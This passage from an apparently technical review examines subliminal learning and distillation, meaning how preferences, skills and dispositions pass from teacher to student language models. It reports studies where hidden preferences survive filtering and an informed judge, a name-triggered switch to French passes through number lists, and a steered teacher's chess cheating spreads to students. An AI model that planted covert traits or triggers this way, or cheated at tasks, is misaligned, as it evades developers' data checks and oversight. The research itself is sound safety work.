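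where $S_K$ is the set of tokens kept. Suppose that the teacher's ten most probable tokens have a total probability of 80%, and that "bear" is among them at 4%, while the student gives it 0.1%. The gradient is $0.8 \times 0.001 - 0.04 = -0.0392$, so training raises the logit for "bear". It stops only when the student's probability reaches $0.04/0.8$, or 5%, which is higher than the teacher's own. Overshooting of this kind may be one reason why keeping 5 to 30 tokens transferred more of the preference than keeping the full vocabulary.

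They then deleted 43 spellings of ten animals' names from both models' outputs before computing the loss. The logit for "bear" therefore received no gradient, and it could change only if training on other tokens changed the activations it is computed from. With $K = 10$, transfer from Pythia-160M to a student with the same base fell sharply but some remained, while almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

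This result suggests that the student can pick up the preference in two ways. It can directly copy a raised probability for the animal's name, which works between any models whose vocabularies can be matched. It can also learn the preference indirectly, from the probabilities of other words. A shared base helps with the indirect route, which requires the student's weights to link those words to bears much as the teacher's do.

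The evidence for this division is limited. Related words such as "cub" may have still counted toward the loss, so the remaining same-model transfer may not all be indirect. The test without animal names covered only one cross-model direction, and the two models differ in size as well as seed. The indirect route also can't depend entirely on a shared base, because a list of numbers with no animal names still passed a weak preference between different models.

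### What number frequencies can carry

Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the number lists. They recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They took lists from the untuned base and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so the numbers no longer depended on the prompt or on one another. In three Pythia-160M variants, students with the teacher's base still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the teacher's real lists. In four OLMo models, they acquired 5% to 36% as much.

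The particular numbers matter, since giving their frequencies to different numbers of the same length reduced transfer to near the control level in five of six Pythia comparisons. The signal may take a different form in Cloud and colleagues' larger chat model, where shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed it.

The Pythia percentages partly reflect the experiment's design. The teachers had learned to stop after naming an animal, and they also stopped early when writing numbers. The real lists in this comparison averaged 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, while the artificial ones had about ten. For the dog preference in the finished Pythia-160M, artificial lists retained 62% of the transfer with ten numbers but only 29% with one. A one-number list also has no order, so it is less surprising that these teachers' signal survived the loss of order.

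*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* attributes the effect to accidental connections in the weights. Some transfer occurs between separately trained models, which would be impossible if those connections were entirely peculiar to one model. Models may share some links between numbers and animals because they learned from similar text. The Pythia variants all learned from the same collection, and the OLMo collections also consist largely of web text. Nobody has tested two models whose pretraining texts have little in common. Tang and colleagues tried the artificial lists only within single pretraining runs, so it is unclear whether frequencies carry the signal between models.

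### Good teachers and good students

Swapping which of two models is the teacher often makes a large difference to how well a trait passes. The models have the same amount in common either way, so that amount alone can't decide the outcome. Under on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed its bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8B about as well as to a copy of itself, but acquired little from any of them. In all four failures among the 30 pairs, Pythia-160M was the student and the teacher had at least a billion weights.

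The number experiments show similar differences between models of the same size. OLMo models pretrained on the C4 text collection were comparatively strong teachers, and those pretrained on Dolma were comparatively good students. How well a model teaches or learns can also change with the trait.

Tang and colleagues also studied the two abilities using checkpoints from a single pretraining run. When teacher and student started from the same early checkpoint, number lists transferred little of the teacher's preference for an animal. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining, at a point that varied between models. The early teachers already had a nearly perfect preference for the animal, so neither a shared base nor a strongly biased teacher guarantees transfer.

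They next paired checkpoints from between 75,000 and 143,000 steps. Some checkpoints taught better than they learned. Teachers from step 85,000 of Pythia-160M, for example, had more effect on students from later checkpoints than on students from step 85,000 itself. A simple formula fitted the whole grid:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s + c\, e^{-|t-s|/L}$$

$M_{ts}$ is the transfer from teacher checkpoint $t$ to student checkpoint $s$, $a_t$ is how well the teacher teaches, and $b_s$ is how well the student learns. The last term adds a bonus for checkpoints that are close together, where $c$ is the size of the bonus and $L$ sets how quickly it fades with distance. Across 13 Pythia grids, the product $a_t b_s$ alone explained 85% to 97% of the variation, and adding the bonus raised this to 95% to 98%. Closeness had some effect, but how well the teacher taught and the student learned mattered more.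 But all the checkpoints in a grid share at least the first 75,000 training steps, so the fit does not show how much closeness would matter between unrelated models.

With on-policy distillation, both abilities appeared much earlier. Teachers from step 2,000 could pass on the bear preference to later students, but students from step 2,000 picked up almost none of it from later teachers, even though those teachers had a stronger preference. This held in all 33 grids, including those between models with different seeds. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the student was a poor learner or the teacher a poor source.

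A small test of the 410M models in PolyPythia, a set of Pythia variants with different seeds, found a similar pattern with another kind of data. Each teacher, steered towards entertainment topics, chose between two existing answers to each of thousands of ordinary questions, and students learned to favour its choices. The experiment crossed five teacher seeds with five student seeds. Two of the five seeds accounted for most of the successful teaching and learning, including with each other, whereas only the five pairs with matching seeds should have worked if a shared start were necessary. The test covered a single trait, so the pattern could be specific to it. The variants were meant to differ in both initial weights and data order, so the mislabelled 160M "weight-seed" models do not affect the result, but the test cannot separate the effects of weights and data order.

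### Matching the part that reads the activations

In small digit classifiers, as Brockers and colleagues found, compatible output layers can be enough for transfer. A simple case shows why. Let $g_T$ and $g_S$ be the values of the last hidden layer in the teacher and student for some input, and suppose that both networks use the same auxiliary output weights $W_h$ and class output weights $W_z$. A student that matches the auxiliary outputs has

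$$W_h\, g_S = W_h\, g_T$$

If there are at least as many independent auxiliary outputs as hidden units, the student can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs only when $g_S = g_T$, so the class outputs $W_z\, g_S$ and $W_z\, g_T$ must be equal too. This holds whatever initial weights the layers below had. With fewer auxiliary outputs, matching them on one input determines only part of the hidden layer's activations. The match also has to extend from the noise images used in training to real digits.

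A language model uses the same output matrix to compute probabilities for numbers and animal names. Models with a common base start with the same matrix. Separately trained models have different matrices, but similar pretraining text might make those matrices relate some words in similar ways. That would fit the weak transfer between different models, though nobody has tested it directly.

The component that reads the student's activations can even belong to another network. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from a teacher told to love a particular animal, colour, pattern, art style or object. The base model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images. They showed each student images unrelated to its trait and measured how far its internal representations had moved towards those of images of the trait.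 In 53 of the 56 students, they had moved in that direction. For animals and colours, the average movement was 5.4% of the distance between images of the trait and other images of the same kind after training on 100,000 lists, and 0.8% after training on 10,000.

The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same base model to process its prompts. Amjith and colleagues replaced that model with a student and left the rest of the generator unchanged. When the student's trait was cats, images for "My favorite cute creature" showed a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Students whose trait was a colour or art style barely changed the images. The unchanged parts of the generator had never been trained on the number lists, but they had been trained to use the base model's activations, and the student's activations were still similar enough to work.

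Students mostly picked up the topic of the teacher's preference. When the teacher hated cats, its students still named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. But students of a teacher that hated owls or crimson rarely named it as a favourite.

Amjith and colleagues, citing Cloud and colleagues, state that subliminal learning requires a common base. All their experiments use one, so they do not test that requirement, and Tang and colleagues' results show that it is too strong. Amjith and colleagues' experiments do show how far a trait can spread when models start from the same weights.

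### Ordinary text crosses model families more easily

A teacher has many more ways to express a preference that another model could recognise in ordinary sentences than in lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer 52,000 general instructions concisely. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target. Another language model, which had been told how the attack worked, then rated the remaining answers three times, and they discarded any in which it detected favourable sentiment. Most of the answers that remained looked short and neutral.

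The preference passed from teacher to student in nearly all pairings of two teachers with four students. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on answers from a Gemma-3 teacher. Models trained on answers from a teacher without the preference almost never named the target.

| Target | After removing 10% of answers at random | After another check by an informed judge | After another model reworded every answer |
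|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Coming from the teacher's model family gave a student no clear advantage in picking up hidden traits. In another test, with 20,000 answers from Gemma-3, the Reagan preference appeared in 96% of Qwen3-14B's answers and 74% of Llama 3.1 8B's, but in only 6% of Gemma-4-12B's, even though Gemma-4-12B is a later model from the teacher's family. For Catholicism, the rate was higher for Gemma-4-12B (38%) than for Qwen3-14B (12%).

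Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, which connect slight differences in wording and framing to the target. The effect survives rewording, which supports this explanation, because rewording should mostly remove a signal that depended on exact word choices. A test with Catholicism also supports it, since 5,000 open-ended questions gave a success rate above 50%, while questions that allowed less freedom in the answer gave under 20%. Draganov's team also trained a small classifier to tell from a single question and answer which of the four targets, if any, the teacher had loved. It was right about 30% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so individual answers contained a faint trace of the target.

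The associations remain unidentified. The answers that the informed judge removed from the United Kingdom data included a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful". The remaining answers may contain weaker cues of the same sort. If so, this differs from passing a preference through numbers, because the student needs only a similar knowledge of English to learn from a British turn of phrase, not the teacher's weights.

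A teacher can influence a student from another model family solely by selecting which existing examples the student trains on. Tang and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues as a second case of preferences passing between families through filtered text. As Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a prompted teacher scores existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers by how well they agree with its prompt, and the student trains on the highest-scoring pairs.

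Hu and colleagues also found that data can contain a signal of the teacher's trait even when the student does not acquire it. They searched for the written prompt that made a set of teacher-written numbers most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt they found named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. The search also found the trait in data from models whose students had not acquired it. Some of those students did acquire it when training changed only their embedding matrix. These searches used the teacher's own base model, for which the original prompt should fit the numbers best. Another model assigns different probabilities to the same numbers, so a different prompt might fit them better, which would make the trait harder to recover.

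## What does a student take from its own base rather than from its teacher?

A student can get a property from the weights it starts with or from the data its teacher supplies. A few comparisons can separate these two sources when the student and teacher have different bases, but when they share a base, it is hard to tell which source a resemblance comes from.

| Compare the student with | What the two have in common | What a close resemblance suggests |
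|---|---|---|
| Its teacher | The teacher's outputs | The property came through the data |
| Its own base | The starting weights | The property was there before distillation |
| A student of the same base with another teacher | The starting weights | The property does not depend on the teacher |
| A student of the same teacher on another base | The training data | The property does not depend on the base |

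Each comparison needs a control pair of unrelated models, because language models that learn from similar text resemble one another anyway.

The best-known real case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's developers fine-tuned six smaller models for two or three passes through 800,000 samples. Four of these students started from Qwen2.5 models, two of which specialised in mathematics, and the other two from Llama models. None could start from R1's weights because R1 is far larger than any of them.

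### The base shows in the weights and the teacher in the writing

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, compared R1's 14B student with its base, Qwen2.5-14B, using several measures. A score of 1 means a perfect match, but scores from different measures are not on a common scale.

| Property compared | Similarity of the student to its base |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.99 |
| Shifts in attention | 0.99 |
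| Activations | 0.75 |
| Output scores | 0.51 |

The attention measure uses 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how the swap changes each head's attention and compares these changes across models with CKA. Unrelated model families score below 0.22. A high score is good evidence of shared ancestry but poor evidence that the mechanism is unchanged, because a Llama-2 model still scored 0.99 after training on another 700 billion tokens. The drop in activation similarity may also be unusual, since two other models distilled in the style of R1 scored 0.98 and 0.99.

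Students also resemble their bases in what they predict. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave models 250 short prompts, mostly about facts, and compared the 20 most probable tokens in a layer near the output. When 33 candidate models were ranked by similarity to each of five R1 students, the true base always came first or second. R1 itself was not a candidate, so the ranking does not show whether the students were closer to their bases than to their teacher. The 14B student's closest match was another R1 student with a different Qwen base, which may reflect their shared teacher or only the similarity among Qwen models.

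Models can make similar predictions without sharing weights. Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same text, had an overlap of 0.48. The average overlap was 0.39 between R1 students and their bases, and 0.22 between models with no known relationship.

The teacher is easiest to recognise in the reasoning text. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) picked R1 out of ten possible teachers for all seven students tested, six of which were DeepSeek's own. Given only the final answers, it never picked R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tests for R1's signature in short sequences of parts of speech, measured against the student's base. It found the signature in two of the Qwen students and in all twelve models that other developers had made by training those students further. Even so, *Every Model Leaves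 a Trace* (2026) could readily distinguish students from their teachers in tests on Llama, Gemma and Mistral pairs.

### What distillation changes inside

The studies of R1's students described here examine how far each student has moved from its base. None of them compares a student's internal computation with R1's.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained a crosscoder on three Qwen students and their bases. A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one list of features, each of which has a direction in both models. If $d$ is the size of a feature's direction, its balance between the two is

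$$\frac{d_{\text{student}}}{d_{\text{student}} + d_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the student. Most of the 32,768 features were close to 0.5. The features most specific to the student included some for doubting an earlier step, often with the word "wait", and for checking a calculation.

Removing a set of such features made words like "Wait" and "Therefore" less likely in the student but had little effect on the base. However, Baek and Tegmark had selected features with larger directions in the student, so removing them was likely to affect the student more anyway.

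A student's new behaviour can still depend on something already present in its base. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They ran R1's 8B Llama student and its base on the same reasoning text, which the student had written. In each model, they averaged the activations from shortly before the student backtracked and subtracted the overall average. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

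Adding the base's vector to the student increased backtracking about as much as adding the student's own vector did. Neither vector made the base backtrack. The direction therefore existed before distillation, but it triggered backtracking only in the student. It is at most part of the mechanism, because the student sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and often did not when it was present. The study covers only one student.

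In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's ability they could rebuild in its base model. The base model wrote the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to determine which of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step should come next, and used a matching steering vector to push the base model towards it. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed.

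Three of their models started from the same Qwen2.5-32B base:

| Model | Training | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, MATH500 | Gap closed, other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1's 32B student | Imitation of R1 | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three models answered between 97% and 98% correctly, so the differences do not come from how good the finished models are. Across all sizes, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and about 8% for R1's students. (The paper's own figure of 11% for distilled models fits its results only if QwQ-32B is included.)

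Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead be worse at capturing what distillation changes. The comparison also varies both the training method and the source of the data. A cleaner test would train two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, each with answers from a different teacher.

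The two steering studies have consistent results for the Llama student, although they seem to disagree about whether distillation adds anything new. In one study, steering the base closed essentially none of the gap, and in the other, Ward and colleagues could not make the same base backtrack. The student appears to have kept many of its base's representations and learned new ways of using them.

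### A habit that mostly stayed behind

R1 refuses or deflects many questions about Chinese politics, usually skipping its reasoning and giving a stock answer in line with the government's position. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored and three other models did not treat as harmful. R1's six students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. Some drop was expected because the researchers chose questions that R1 had censored. But R1 also censored all 30 new questions in 66 of 96 topic categories, so the selection explains little of the difference.

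The students' bases could easily have learned to censor their answers. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. The fine-tuned model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other sensitive topics, while its scores on mathematics and science stayed roughly the same.

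The most likely explanation is that the 800,000 samples contained very few censored answers, though Naseh and colleagues did not check this. Models with other bases did not acquire R1's censorship, one of its most consistent habits, even after training on a large amount of R1's output. The result provides little evidence about whether a student with R1's own base would have acquired it.

### Keeping the training and changing the start

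Instead of distilling a model's outputs, engineers can transfer the change in weights that its training produced, which tests more directly whether two starting points are interchangeable. If $m_s$ is the source base and $m_s'$ its fine-tuned version, the target base $m_t$ becomes

$$m_t + (m_s' - m_s)$$

For a weight change to have the same effect on two bases, the bases must have the same shape and their units must correspond. For example, two networks can compute $|x|$ with the same hidden units in opposite orders. If fine-tuning raises the outgoing weight of the first network's first unit from 1 to 2, that network's output doubles for positive inputs. Adding the same change to the second network doubles its output for negative inputs instead.

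The weights of two models are much more likely to correspond if the models share an origin. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared models with Llama-3.1-8B weight by weight and found that its fine-tuned versions differed from it only slightly, while models from the Mistral-7B family differed far more.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the weight changes that instruction tuning made to Llama 3.0 8B and added them to the Llama 3.1 8B base. Without further training, the newer base's score on a test of following instructions rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of the official instruction-tuned version. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, compared with 86.5% for the official version. The success of this addition suggests that the two bases' weights largely correspond.

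To find out when the method fails, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from a single OLMo 2 7B training run, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data, and applied the resulting weight changes from each checkpoint to the others. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for three of the checkpoints.

| Receiving checkpoint | Nothing added | Difference from step 300,000 | Difference from step 929,000 | Difference from end of final stage | Fine-tuned directly |
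|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 300,000 | 13.2% | – | 14.3% | 11.9% | 45.1% |
| Step 929,000, end of main pretraining | 24.4% | 32.0% | – | 24.0% | 60.4% |
| End of final stage | 65.5% | 19.6% | 70.3% | – | 75.5% |

Transfer did not always work between checkpoints from the same training run. The difference from step 300,000 cut the finished model's accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%. But between two checkpoints within the final stage, transfer worked slightly better than fine-tuning the later one directly (77.1% versus 75.5%).

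Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to linear connectivity, but they infer this from the accuracies. Linear connectivity can't be the whole explanation, because a barrier is the same in both directions, yet the difference from step 929,000 improved the finished model while the reverse transfer did nothing for the earlier one. Lin and colleagues also suggest that more capable models make better use of a transferred difference, which would account for the asymmetry.

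When two bases come from separate pretraining runs, reordering the units can restore some of the correspondence. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, applied one image classifier's training updates to another's starting weights, in up to 40 steps. At each step, an algorithm looks for the reordering $\pi$ that best matches the two networks' gradients so far. In simplified form, the second network then moves by

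$$\theta_2^{t} = \theta_2^{t-1} + \pi\,(\theta_1^{t} - \theta_1^{t-1})$$

Plain addition always failed between networks pretrained separately on ImageNet. With reordering, accuracy rose well above that of plain addition until about the middle of the path, then fell. Ordinary fine-tuning was still faster from the best point on the path than from the pretrained weights.

After that extra fine-tuning, the network was in nearly the same basin as one fine-tuned directly from the second start. A mild barrier still separated the first network, reordered to match, from that basin. Chijiwa takes this as a sign that the result inherited its mechanism from the second start. The evidence is fairly weak, since networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained start usually share a basin anyway and can still rely on different features. The experiment does show that the borrowed updates had not moved the network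 out of the region its own start led to.

A second test gives better evidence of what the starting point contributes. The first network, which supplied the updates, had been pretrained on only 10% of ImageNet and had an accuracy of about 50%, while the second had been pretrained on all of it and had an accuracy of about 72%. After the transfer, the second network generalised to new images better than the first. The updates carried over some of what the first network had learned about the new task without its poorer generalisation.

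*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) also realigns units to transfer fine-tuning between versions of a transformer. If the versions differ in depth, it suggests removing layers from the deeper one or repeating the last block of the shallower one.

### Students cut out of their teacher

When developers make a student by pruning its teacher, how much of the teacher's internal organisation survives depends on which parts they remove. Zhang and colleagues pruned 20% of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in three ways and compared the results with the originals:

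| What the pruning removes | Activations, Llama | Activations, Qwen | Attention shifts, Llama | Attention shifts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parts | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| The smallest weights | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| The parts estimated to affect the loss least | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

A pruned model can keep 80% of its parent's weights and still look almost unrelated to it by the activation measure. The attention measure hardly changes, which is another reason to doubt that it would detect a change of mechanism.

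These models were pruned but not distilled, so the figures describe a possible starting point for a student rather than a finished student. To measure what the inherited parts contribute, researchers would have to train two students of the same shape on the same teacher's outputs, one starting from the inherited weights and one from random weights. They would then need to compare each student's internal computation with the teacher's, because a difference in accuracy might just mean that the inherited weights made training easier.

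### Abilities the teacher never had

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared starting points in this way, using a teacher that lacked an ability that one student started with. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a teacher on English only. They then trained both the bilingual model and a randomly initialized model of the same architecture to match the teacher's outputs on text in both languages. Both students came very close.

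Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean quickly relearned it. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. The results were similar when the missing ability was multiplication and division.

The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Distillation had suppressed the bilingual model's Korean without removing what made it easy to relearn. A student built on a released base, as R1's students were, may therefore keep abilities that its teacher lacks and that ordinary tests of its outputs do not reveal.

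A random start removes such leftovers but requires training the student from scratch. Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise by damaging the weights instead of replacing them. They first trained a model to suppress an ability, then made a student from a weakened copy of it:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights of the usual starting size. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the student starts from scratch. Stanton and colleagues used a similar mixture to test how close to its teacher a student must start to copy it. Here the student must recover the abilities the suppressed model still shows without recovering the suppressed ones.

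In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.1, so the damage came mostly from shrinking the weights, with a little noise. Distillation continued until the student regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the abilities to be kept or completed one pass through the pretraining data. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the suppressed ability slower to return. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a noticeable difference, and the benefit grew roughly in proportion to the training required. For multiplication and division, the improvement was meaningful only from about 0.55. The value of $\beta$ mattered much less.

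More heavily damaged students also needed longer distillation, so these results do not separate the effect of the damage from that of the extra training. At the strongest settings, the students resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much compute.

Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model, to suppress knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. They shrank its weights by a quarter and added no noise. The knowledge returned more slowly than after suppression alone, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. They suspect that the model had too little training to recover from the damage, since they distilled it on text amounting to only 0.015% of its pretraining data.

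## Which dispositions can a student inherit through a shared base?

Like the bilingual student's Korean, a distilled student's disposition, such as a readiness to cheat, may have come from one of several sources. The base may already have had it, in which case teacher and student both inherited it and the teacher didn't pass it on. The teacher may have acquired it later and passed it on to the student. Or the student's own training may have produced it, whatever the teacher was like.

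Researchers can separate these sources with a control student, which trains in the same way on the outputs of a teacher without the disposition. If $D$ is how strongly a model shows the disposition, then

$$D_{\text{student}} = D_{\text{base}} + (D_{\text{control}} - D_{\text{base}}) + (D_{\text{student}} - D_{\text{control}})$$

The middle term is the effect of the training itself, and the last term is the teacher's contribution. Comparing the student only with its base measures the sum of the two.

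### Dispositions already in the base

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested how far pretraining determines a model's cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds. They scored every model on 32 biases, then measured how well the models grouped by base and by instruction data, using a silhouette score that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and further apart. Grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned followed the same pattern.

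A score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap heavily. The biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. On one test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgement of an argument, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50 after each was fine-tuned on its usual instruction data. When the researchers swapped the data, most models kept the sign typical of their base. The base seems to influence which bias fine-tuning brings out, even when it hardly shows that bias beforehand.

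*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It adds misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, and counts how often a model switches from a correct answer to the one the cue suggests.

| Model family | Switches, base | Switches, instruction-tuned |
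|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the habit of switching answers to follow a cue came almost entirely from later training. The base models rarely switched, but this alone does not prove that they resisted cues, because a model that gave the same letter to every question would also never switch. However, the base models' activations also contained little information about whether the tuned version would give in, after Gupta and colleagues controlled for question difficulty.

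Qwen is the exception, possibly because of how it was trained. Earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models helped filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and generated some of it, so a base can be partly a student of older models. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this caused the habit.

### Changes from the student's own training

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tracked animal preferences throughout fine-tuning in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and included control students whose teachers had no special preference. Training on number lists from these neutral teachers changed the average probability of the chosen animals by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Training on their solutions to mathematics problems had a larger effect in one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where the average fell by 0.75 points and results for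 individual animals varied widely.

The size of these shifts depended strongly on how probable the animal was to begin with. A student's strongest existing preferences are therefore most likely to shift for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Preferences also rose and fell during training, so measuring only at the end could miss a temporary preference.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

Most work on subliminal learning concerns simple preferences, which a short instruction could also produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether more complex traits also pass from teacher to student. The table gives its main results for students that share their teacher's base.

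| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To predict a random network's outputs ($R^2$) | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 general answers | 0.27 (linear fit) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| To count letters | 11,000 general answers | 27.3% (untuned base) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| To answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | About 90,000 number lists | 0% (same student, other prompts) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
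| To cheat at a chess task | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% (untuned base) | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The random network is the clearest test of where a student's ability comes from. It turns four whole numbers into four others using 420 random weights, so a model could not learn the mapping from pretraining or from training on ordinary text. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The researchers then removed all text that contained digits or words from the task's prompt. They also masked digits, number words and similar tokens in the teacher's probabilities. The student trained on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position.

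The student's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that it predicted, was 0.38. A linear formula fitted to the real examples reached 0.27, so the student had learned something beyond a linear approximation. The 0.38 was the best result of three attempts. With two other random networks, students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below linear fits of 0.27 and 0.26. Those students had still learned part of the mapping, since always giving the average answer scores zero.

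A student trained only on the teacher's text, without its probabilities, picked up the form of the answers more easily than the skill. Its $R^2$ was 0.00, but it always answered with four whole numbers, which the untuned base did only 0.1% of the time.

Letter counting did pass through the teacher's text alone, even though the filter removed anything about letters or spelling, perhaps because the base could already do it a little. With LoRA on all layers, the student scored 44.1%, its control 26.6%, and the base 27.3%. By the formula above, training itself subtracted 0.7 points and the teacher added 17.5. The higher figure of 59.8% came from restricting LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student.

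Restricting LoRA to the attention layers mattered even more for the switch to French. With LoRA of the same rank on all attention and feed-forward layers, students answered in French at most 1% of the time. With attention layers only, three students, each with its own teacher, reached 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. They also switched for names the teacher had not trained on (20.2% on average), but never for male names or prompts without a name. The number lists contained no names or French, yet the students learned both to switch to French and when to do it. To strengthen the signal, the researchers kept only the half of the lists most typical of the teacher, which a developer would have no reason to do.

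Cheating at chess is the only one of the four traits that resembles realistic misbehaviour. The model plays an opponent it can beat only by breaking the rules. A steering vector made the teacher cheat, and three students trained on its numbers and probabilities cheated in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of games. With 64 games per student, each figure has a standard error of about six points. Control students, whose teachers were unsteered or steered at random, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so the steered teacher raised the rate by at least 51 points on average. The base already cheated in about one game in nine, so the teacher strengthened an existing disposition instead of creating a new one.

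These results also show a limit of the steering-vector account of Blank and colleagues. A vector trained directly on the random-network task and added at one layer matched the student on ordinary test inputs. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's $R^2$ fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. The student had learned something that a single vector at one layer did not capture, although several vectors at different layers might do better.

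One student, Nemotron-3-Nano, had a different base from its teacher. After Dubiński and colleagues trained it on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for its untuned base. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. But the test had equal numbers of each answer from 0 to 10, so a model that always gave the same number would score 9.1%. Nemotron therefore began with almost no visible ability to strengthen, while Qwen began at 27.3%. The experiments establish that complex traits can pass between models that share a base, but not that the bases have to match, because only one mismatched pair was tested and its two models differ in more than their weights.

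### Misalignment through three kinds of training

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied a broader disposition: giving harmful answers. They fine-tuned each teacher on 4,100 bad answers about one topic (medicine, finance or sport) in one kind of task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Such narrow training often makes a model misbehave far outside that topic, an effect called emergent misalignment.

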